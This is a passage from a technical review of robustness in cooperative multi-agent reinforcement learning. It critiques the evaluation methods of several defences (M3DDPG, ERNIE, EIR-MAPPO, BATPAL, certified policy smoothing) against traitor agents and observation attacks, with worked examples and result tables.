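Switching off GAE cut the return on HalfCheetah by 66%. Switching off parameter sharing raised the return by 47% on HalfCheetah but cut it by 38% on 3m. The 2s3z returns exceed SMAC's usual maximum of about 20, so that task's reward scale must differ from the standard one. The results support the researchers' claim that none of the three techniques helps everywhere, but not the summary table's unqualified recommendation to turn GAE and PopArt off. They also can't show how the techniques affect robustness on these benchmarks, because the tests involved no disturbance.

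The researchers also used regression to estimate how well the benefit of each choice on its own carried over when they combined the best choices for each task. Leaky ReLU and switching GAE off both had significantly negative weights over all measures (−0.24 and −0.57), although the summary table recommends both. Parameter sharing had a positive weight (0.89), apparently because it helped in traffic tasks with identical agents. A faster critic also had a positive weight (0.78), so the evidence for that recommendation is more consistent.

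The percentages in this part of the study can also mislead. The researchers measure the effect of a choice as

$$\frac{R_{new} - R_{default}}{R_{default} - R_{untrained}}$$

If an untrained team earns 10, the default team 12 and a modified team 16, the improvement is 200%, although the return rose by only a third. The denominator becomes very small when the default team learned little on a task, or when a severe disturbance leaves it hardly better than an untrained team. This may explain why a single choice could change robustness by up to 1,123% but undisturbed performance by at most 190%. The researchers limit extreme values before averaging, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

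The significance tests look stronger than they are. Several use 162 pairs of scores, which matches 18 tasks times three algorithms times three measures. But the three measures describe the same trained teams, so at most 54 of the comparisons are separate. The test of parameter sharing also has 162 pairs, even though HAPPO doesn't support sharing, according to the appendix.

### Choosing and testing on the same measures

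The clearest problem is with early stopping. At each evaluation during training, the researchers add up undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience, and save the team with the highest total. They then compare the saved team with the team from the last evaluation on the same three measures. The saved team's total can't be lower, because the last team was one of the candidates.

Chance alone can make this look like an improvement. If a team has stopped changing and the researchers evaluate it 20 times, with some random error in each total, the highest total will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. Testing the saved team again on new episodes, as in the protocol of Gorsane and colleagues, would remove this bias, but the paper describes no such test. It reports that early stopping raised undisturbed performance by 2.85%, robustness by 13.62% and resilience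 by 2.48%. Some of the gain may be real, since robustness can keep changing after ordinary performance has levelled off, but these figures don't show how much.

The choice also uses the same disturbances as the final test. New episodes would not fix that, because the team would still face attacks used to select it. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker will do can't select a team this way. A better test would select the team on some disturbances and test it on others, for instance selecting on observation noise and testing on harmful actions. The study found that robustness carries over poorly between types of disturbance, which suggests that the gain would shrink under such a test.

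The same issue affects the main reported improvements. The researchers searched for the choices that maximised the combined score on each task, then reported average gains of 52.60% in undisturbed performance, 34.78% in robustness and 60.34% in resilience. If they trained the combined teams from scratch, luck in the earlier runs matters less, but they still measured the gains on the same tasks and disturbances that guided their choices.

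Their trial with ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams, is a better check because they had selected the settings on teams trained without ERNIE. With those settings, ERNIE teams improved by 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96% on the same three measures over ERNIE teams with the default settings. This is good evidence that the settings work with another training method. It also means that researchers who compare a carefully tuned defence with an untuned baseline could easily credit the defence with gains that come from tuning.

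All three algorithms learn through policy gradients. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the need for continuous control. The study therefore provides no evidence about QMIX or VDN, which many of the StarCraft attacks target. Several of its findings, including those on GAE and entropy-based exploration, concern components that QMIX and VDN don't have. MARLSafe tests QMIX, but its two maps and 32 battles per condition are too few to make up for the missing evidence.

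### What Robust Gymnasium standardises

Researchers who want to repeat such tests need common definitions of the disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides software that places a "disruptor" at a fixed point between the agent and its environment. One kind of disruptor alters the observed state or reward, another alters the action before it takes effect, and a third changes the environment itself. The user chooses whether the changes are random or adversarial, how large they are, and how often they occur. The user can then apply the same settings to any supported task, which makes it easier to state a threat model precisely.

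The software covers more than 60 tasks, including 12 multi-agent tasks from Multi-Agent MuJoCo. The agents in these 12 tasks usually share one body, so the tasks don't test cooperation between separate units as SMAC or foraging does. The paper lists disturbances to states, actions and rewards for the multi-agent tasks, but not to the physical dynamics.

Gu and colleagues distinguish two test procedures. In "post-training" tests, the disturbance appears only after training, which matches this report's definition of robustness. In "in-training" tests, it is present during both training and testing, so the policy can adapt to it. The distinction matters most for reward noise, which can harm a policy only during training because a finished policy doesn't use rewards to choose actions.

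Their multi-agent trial used the in-training procedure on a running robot controlled by two agents, with three joints each. With five seeds, the returns of both MAPPO and IPPO fell when Gaussian noise affected the states, actions or rewards of both agents. MAPPO lost less when the noise affected only some of the agents or signals. These results measure how well the algorithms learn under noise, so they can't be compared directly with the scores of fixed teams in MARLSafe or the larger study. The trial also has no adversary. The paper uses a language model to choose harmful observations only for a single-agent robot, where they did more damage than uniform noise.

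The code released with *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience* is closer to what a cooperative benchmark needs. It supports SMAC, SMACv2, the particle tasks, Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Google Research Football, and can test a trained team if its owner supplies functions to load it, reset it and return its actions. Neither collection includes communication faults among its standard disturbances. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) tests delays, lost messages and limited bandwidth in small grid worlds, and its full set of tests runs in under five minutes on one processor. Because it tests faults rather than attacks, a team that passes could still fail against someone who chooses which messages to delay or drop.

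## Trials of defences

A foraging example with invented numbers shows how much reward an agent gives up by preparing for a traitor in different ways. Agent 1 stands next to an item that it can load only with agent 2's help. Waiting for agent 2 earns a reward of 1 if agent 2 is loyal and 0 if it is a traitor, while leaving to collect a smaller item alone earns 0.4. Half of all partners are traitors. Before deciding, agent 1 sees whether agent 2 walks away from the item, which traitors do 90% of the time and loyal partners do 20% of the time.

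| Agent 1's rule | Loyal partner | Traitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst and leave | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Use only the 50% prior and wait | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Leave only if agent 2 walks away | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

An agent that assumes its partner is a traitor is best protected against one, but it loses most of the benefit of a loyal partner. This is usually why robust training lowers clean performance, the score without an attack. An agent that monitors its partner's behaviour recovers most of that loss, provided that traitors behave differently from loyal agents.

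### Minimax training: M3DDPG

M3DDPG, a 2019 extension of MADDPG, assumes the worst within a small budget. Each agent chooses its action as if all its teammates' actions were about to shift in the most harmful direction:

$$\max_{a_i}\ \min_{\lVert \delta_j \rVert \leq \epsilon,\ j \neq i} Q_i(x,\ a_i,\ a_{-i} + \delta_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions and $\delta_{-i}$ for the shifts. A small $\epsilon$ prepares the agent for teammates that make small errors, but not for a traitor, which can choose any action. A large $\epsilon$ prepares the agent for a team made up entirely of traitors, which is unlikely, and so makes it too cautious.

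Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, tested M3DDPG on a StarCraft map with four Marines against three. They froze the trained team and then trained an attacker to control one Marine. That Marine walked away from the battle and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last one to face all three enemies alone. Plain MADDPG failed in the same way. With no attack, both methods performed about as well as the paper's own defence, but under attack they scored much lower. The comparison is imperfect because M3DDPG needs a critic that takes actions as input, so it can't run on MAPPO, which the paper's defence uses.

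### Smooth policies: ERNIE

ERNIE, from Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, targets the sensitivity that observation attacks exploit. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \epsilon} D\big(\pi_i(o_i + \delta),\ \pi_i(o_i)\big)\Big]$$

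$D$ measures how far the action probabilities move when the observation changes by $\delta$. At each update, the method takes a few gradient steps to search for the $\delta$ that moves them most, then trains the policy to react less to it. Optimising the policy and $\delta$ against each other can make training unstable, so the policy's gradient also accounts for how the worst $\delta$ would change with the policy. This arrangement is called a Stackelberg game.

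Bukharin and colleagues prove that a smooth policy loses little under any bounded change to its input. If distances between observations change the action probabilities by at most $L$ times as much (in the L1 norm), and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

$$\lvert V^{\pi} - V^{\tilde\pi} \rvert \leq \frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy acting on altered observations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is $20{,}000\,L\epsilon$, while the values of two policies can never differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if $L\epsilon$ is below 0.01, meaning that the attacker can move less than half a percentage point of probability between actions. For a team, the changes in the members' action probabilities add up, so five agents have to share that allowance. The theorem explains why smoothness should help, but it doesn't guarantee much for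 a realistic team.

Smoothness can also conflict with the task. For example, a StarCraft unit should shoot when an enemy is just inside its attack range but move when the enemy is just outside it. The researchers acknowledge that real environments aren't always smooth and suggest varying $\lambda$ with the state.

The researchers trained ERNIE without disturbances on two kinds of task. In the first, four traffic-light controllers managed a two-by-two grid. ERNIE kept a steadier reward than its unprotected baseline when the researchers changed the cars' speed, the traffic flow or the road layout, or added observation noise. A comparison method that trained with random changes instead of worst-case ones coped well with Gaussian noise but badly with new car speeds. Over ten training runs, the best runs of all methods scored similarly, and ERNIE's advantage came from having fewer bad runs. In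 the second kind of task, the particle environments, ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG at every noise level. M3DDPG also gave some protection against noise, although it was designed to protect against harmful actions.

These tests used noise and changed conditions, so they show little about an attacker who looks for ERNIE's remaining weaknesses. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports average win rates of 97.5%, 81.1% and 76.6% for ERNIE's VDN teams in three test settings. It also reports that its own defence, WALL, beat the other methods with and without attacks, but WALL trains against the Wolfpack attack that the paper uses in its tests. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that better tuning alone brought large average gains for robust training methods.

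A second version, ERNIE-A, penalises the critic if its estimate changes a lot when one agent changes its action. In the traffic task, it kept a higher reward than two baselines when an adversary replaced a random agent's action 3% or 5% of the time. This penalty suits tasks in which no single agent's action has much effect on the reward. In the pallet task, one robot's change of action can cut the reward from 8 to −12, and a critic trained to give similar estimates for both outcomes can't guide the robots towards pushing together.

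### Suspecting a traitor: EIR-MAPPO

EIR-MAPPO, the defence of Li and colleagues, follows the third rule in the foraging example. It treats the task as a Bayesian game, in which each agent has a hidden type. At the start of an episode, at most one agent becomes a traitor, and the others don't know which. Each agent keeps a belief $b_i$, the probability of each possible arrangement of types given its own history, and acts on it:

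$$\max_{\pi(\cdot \mid h, b)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the arrangement of types and $\hat\pi$ is the traitor's policy. Computing exact beliefs would require knowing the teammates' policies, so a network estimates the beliefs from the agent's history. The network can learn to do this because the traitor's identity is known in every training episode. The traitor learns faster than the team, so the team trains against a nearly optimal opponent.

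The researchers prove that acting on beliefs eventually works at least as well as acting on the prior alone, because the beliefs converge to the truth as time goes to infinity. But a StarCraft battle ends after a limited number of steps, and a traitor that behaves normally until the decisive moment gives its teammates little time to learn.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a matrix game, a foraging task with four agents, and the StarCraft map with four Marines against three. In many attack studies, a team's defeat could be due to lost firepower alone. This map avoids that problem because, if one Marine turns traitor, the three loyal ones still face only three enemies and can win without it. The researchers trained a separate attacker against each agent in five trained teams, which makes 20 attacks on this map.

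EIR-MAPPO matched MAPPO when there was no attack, and came close to the highest achievable return under attack in all three tasks. It did as well as a version that always knew who the traitor was. A version without beliefs did worse, and its loyal Marines spread their fire. In one battle, the traitor advanced and two half-healthy Marines retreated as if help was coming, leaving a weaker teammate to die. The version without beliefs was otherwise identical to EIR-MAPPO, so its worse results are good evidence that beliefs help.

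The team also withstood random teammates, attackers trained on other teams, and changes to one agent's observations, none of which it had trained against. Averaged over all the tests, its reward was higher than the baselines' by 5.81% on the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% on StarCraft. Li and colleagues argue that an observation attack matters only through the actions it causes, so a team prepared for harmful actions is also prepared for observation attacks. This argument holds when one agent is misled, but not when an attacker alters every agent's input. In *Empirical Study*, robustness to attacks on actions usually carried over poorly to attacks on observations.

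### BATPAL: an attacker with an unknown goal

EIR-MAPPO prepares a team for a traitor that tries to minimise the team's reward. A broken robot isn't trying to do this, and a thief may only want one robot to deliver its shelf elsewhere. Kazari and Dán designed BATPAL, published at ICLR 2026, for a traitor whose goal the team doesn't know.

In their model, each agent has a type $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Type 0 is loyal, type 1 minimises the team's reward, and the continuum between them stands for every other goal. The aim is to minimise regret, the difference between what the team earns and what it could have earned with the best response to that particular attacker:

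$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(v, \theta)}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi', \rho} - V^{\pi, \rho}\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is the policy of an attacker of type $\theta$ who controls agent $v$. A team that scores 6 against an attacker when 7 was possible has a regret of 1, even if another team scored 9 against a milder one.

Nobody can train against infinitely many goals, and the team never observes a goal anyway. It observes only behaviour and results. BATPAL therefore sorts attackers by the damage they do to a fixed reference team $\pi_0$, trained normally with MAPPO:

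$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{max} - V^{\pi_0, \rho}}{V_{max} - V^v_{min}}$$

$V_{max}$ is the reference team's value without an attack, and $V^v_{min}$ is its value when the most harmful attacker controls agent $v$. On 2s3z, the researchers set these to 15.3 and 4. An attacker that lowers the reference team's value to 10 has a severity of $5.3 / 11.3 = 0.47$. If the range is divided into four equal bands, this attacker falls into the second, which covers values from about 9.7 to 12.5.

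For every band, BATPAL needs the attacker that harms the current team most:

$$\min_\rho\ V^{\pi, \rho} \quad \text{subject to} \quad l \leq V^{\pi_0, \rho} \leq h$$

The limits $l$ and $h$ are the edges of the band. In ordinary constrained learning, the reward and the constraint come from the same episodes. Here, the attacker has to play two sets of episodes, one with the team in training to measure the damage and one with the reference team to check the band. Kazari and Dán turn the constraint into a penalty that grows without limit near the edges:

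$$\min_\rho\ V^{\pi, \rho} - \lambda \log(V^{\pi_0, \rho} - l) - \lambda \log(h - V^{\pi_0, \rho})$$

A version of this method with carefully chosen step sizes provably converges. The practical version uses PPO's clipping to keep updates small, and if an attacker leaves its band, the next update pushes it back towards the middle.

The team trains against all the bands at once. Each agent's belief covers who the traitor is and which band it belongs to. On 2s3z, this gives 21 possibilities (five agents times four bands, plus the case of no traitor).

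Kazari and Dán also prove that a policy tailored to band $k$ of $K$ has a regret of at most $k/K$ of the range from $V_{max}$ to $V^v_{min}$. For the mildest band on 2s3z, this limit is about 2.8, compared with 11.3 if all attackers are in a single band. But the proof assumes that agents see the full state and that each band has its own policy, whereas BATPAL trains one policy that has to infer the band.

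### BATPAL's scores

The table gives win rates on 2s3z, averaged over all choices of victim, with 50 battles for each choice. Generalised Maxmin trains against an attacker that cooperates half the time, while RAP trains against several attackers that all aim for maximum damage. Kazari and Dán adapted both methods from settings with fewer agents. The "known type" column gives win rates for a team that trained against the attacker it faces and knows its type.

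| Attacker | Seen by BATPAL | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Generalised Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO | Known type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 98% | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| Severity 1 | yes | 66% | 49% | 84% | 79% | 58% | 96% |
| Severity 2 | yes | 55% | 12% | 18% | 39% | 11% | 94% |
| Severity 3 | yes | 60% | 9% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 73% |
| Severity 4 | yes | 70% | 7% | 5% | 8% | 0% | 73% |
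| EIR-MAPPO's attacker | no | 38% | 20% | 4% | 17% | 0% | 65% |
| Generalised Maxmin's attacker | no | 50% | 15% | 64% | 47% | 8% | 69% |
| RAP's attacker | no | 51% | 19% | 1% | 58% | 0% | 64% |
| ACT | no | 72% | 35% | 22% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| DYN-1 | no | 52% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 10% | 83% |
| DYN-2 | no | 71% | 56% | 57% | 74% | 38% | 90% |

The attackers ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2 all minimise the team's reward, but DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to look normal, DYN-2 more than DYN-1. None of the defences had trained against these three. BATPAL scored best against them in 11 of 12 comparisons across four environments, all except DYN-2 on 2s3z. This is strong evidence that variety in training helps against unfamiliar attackers.

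When Lin and colleagues took over one Stalker on this map, the team never won. In the known-type results, teams that had trained for the attack won between 64% and 96% of their battles on the same map. Much of the damage in attack studies therefore probably occurs because the teams have never practised without a member. Neither this trial nor Li's includes a team trained with an idle or randomly acting member, a simple control that would show how much of the benefit requires intelligent attackers.

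Attack severity poorly predicted the harm done to BATPAL itself. Its team won 70% of battles against the most severe band and 55% against the second mildest. Kazari and Dán expect damaging attackers to behave more abnormally, which would make them easier to recognise. The result is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

The paper claims that BATPAL "almost always" beats the other defences, even against the attackers those defences trained on. BATPAL does so in 7 of the 12 cases in the main results. On 2s3z, Generalised Maxmin and RAP each did better than BATPAL against the attackers they had trained on. On 11m, one of two extra maps, BATPAL's average win rate under seven attacks was 61%, compared with 59% for RAP.

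The other environments show what robust training cost without an attack. Scores in foraging and Spread run from 0 to 1.

| Environment | Condition | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Generalised Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 agents | no attack | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Foraging, 5 agents | ACT | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Spread, 3 agents | no attack | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
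| Spread, 3 agents | ACT | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| StarCraft MMM, 10 agents | no attack | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| StarCraft MMM, 10 agents | ACT | 89% | 75% | 79% | 78% | 46% |

In foraging, where agents have to rely on each other to load food, BATPAL scored no lower than MAPPO, while the three other defences scored 18 to 38 points lower. The rescaling exaggerates these gaps, because a score of 0 stands for a return of 0.40 and a score of 1 for a return of 0.74. Under ACT, for example, BATPAL's actual return was 0.52 and EIR-MAPPO's was 0.45.

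Removing the beliefs lowered BATPAL's win rate against ACT on 2s3z from 72% to 33%, and replacing the bands with four fixed attackers lowered it to 42%. Using three bands instead of four lowered it to 16%, although the same change made little difference against ACT on MMM (87% versus 89%). The drop to 16% could be partly due to chance in training, and the paper does not report how much these scores vary between runs.

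### Certified smoothing

The trials so far can show only that certain attackers failed. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead prove that no attacker can change an agent's action by altering its observation less than a certain amount. Their method works on a finished QMIX or VDN team. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observation 10,000 times, records the action chosen each time, and takes the most frequent one. If that action has a probability of at least $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has at most $p_B$, the choice stays the same for every change with an L2 norm up to

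$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an agent that picks one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a certified radius of 0.128. If the split is 60 to 40, the radius is only 0.025. Samples can only estimate the two probabilities, so each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, here 1%.

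Certifying an agent's action doesn't guarantee a good result. To find the lowest return an attacker could cause, the researchers simulated the steps that follow, and wherever they couldn't certify an agent's action, they also simulated its second most frequent one. They compared this guaranteed minimum with the return under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the input in the most harmful direction.

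| Team | Agents | Radius at σ = 0.03 | Guaranteed return | Return under PGD | Radius at σ = 0.1 | Guaranteed return | Return under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 2 | 0.012 | 79.84 | 79.84 | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers | 2 | 0.014 | 19.96 | 19.96 | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch | 4 | 0.015 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 0.036 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch | 4 | 0.017 | −20 | −20 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

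PGD never pushed a return below the guarantee. But the guaranteed return can be poor, as with QMIX on Switch, where it is −20. The table also leaves out the teams' returns without smoothing or attack, so readers can't tell how much the noise lowers performance when there is no attack.

The radii are small compared with the perturbations in earlier experiments. Changing all 96 features of a Stalker's observation by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.49, about 13 times the largest radius in the table, though the tasks and their features differ.

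Guarantees weaken as teams grow. A team's radius is that of its least robust member, and a larger team is more likely to include an agent that cannot be certified. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of this at a given step, a team of two can be fully certified 81% of the time, but a team of ten only 35%. The risk of error also grows. If each certificate has a 1% error rate, the chance that at least one of four agents has a false certificate can reach 4% at every step. Lowering the error rate for each agent fixes this but shrinks the radii. The search for the lowest return becomes larger too, since two uncertified agents with two possible actions each have four joint actions, and ten such steps in a row produce about a million sequences.

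Mu and colleagues reduce the statistical burden by giving less weight to agents whose actions matter little. They multiply each agent's p-value, the measure of how easily chance could explain its agreement across samples, by an estimate of the agent's importance to the team's value. For an agent with an importance of 0.1, a p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.005, so the agent can pass a 1% test it would have failed. The product is no longer a p-value, and doubling all rewards would change which agents pass. The method also excludes agents that fail the test from the team's radius, so an attacker could still target them.

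### Attackers who know the defence

Suppose the traitor in the foraging example learns that agent 1 leaves only when its partner walks away. The traitor can then walk up to the item every time and never load. Agent 1 keeps waiting, and its score against traitors falls from 0.36 to 0, although its rule hasn't changed. A test with the original traitors would not have revealed this drop.

On 2s3z, Generalised Maxmin won 64% of battles against the attacker it had trained with but only 1% against RAP's attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* likewise warns that adversarial training often overfits to the altered observations used in training. A fair test therefore requires freezing the finished team and training a new attacker against it.

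| Trial | Main test | Had the team trained against it? | New attacker for the finished team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3DDPG, by Li and colleagues | one traitor | only small changes to all teammates' actions | yes |
| ERNIE | noise, changed conditions | not in training episodes, but the penalty covers small input changes | no |
| EIR-MAPPO, by Li and colleagues | one traitor | same kind, different attacker | yes |
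| BATPAL | ten attackers | four of the ten | not reported |
| Certified smoothing | PGD | no | unnecessary within the certified radius |

For ACT and the two DYN attackers, Kazari and Dán fixed the loyal agents' policies and trained the traitor, but they don't say which defence those policies came from. If ACT had trained successfully against the finished BATPAL team, it should have done at least as much harm as any other attacker in the table, but BATPAL's win rate was 72% against ACT and only 38% against EIR-MAPPO's attacker. ACT therefore either trained with a different team or trained poorly, and a well-trained new attacker would probably reduce BATPAL's win rate on 2s3z to 38% or lower. EIR-MAPPO's near-perfect scores come from the stricter test, but on a map where the loyal agents aren't outnumbered.

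Researchers who propose defences reply that the worst case is the wrong standard. Kazari and Dán point out that faults and attackers with other goals can look very different from a worst-case attack, and that a team prepared only for that attack is poorly prepared for them. Real attackers also need a way to practise against the team. Bukharin and colleagues object to training across many simulated conditions because it requires a long time and expert knowledge of the simulator, neither of which ERNIE's penalty requires.

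Computing time is a good reason to limit what a team trains against, but a weaker reason to skip the final test against a new attacker. BATPAL's training took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary MAPPO's, and 10% to 19% longer than EIR-MAPPO's. Once the team is frozen, finding a new attacker is an ordinary single-agent problem, which Li and colleagues solved 20 times on one map. The argument that real attackers couldn't train this way is stronger for a team that outsiders can't practise against than for a product that anyone can buy.

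Computation becomes a more serious obstacle when several agents may be compromised, because a team of ten has ten possible single traitors but 120 possible groups of three. Kazari and Dán trained a version of BATPAL for three traitors on MMM. Against ACT with two traitors, it won 32% of battles, compared with 24% for RAP and 6% for Generalised Maxmin. None of the three defences won a battle against ACT with three traitors.
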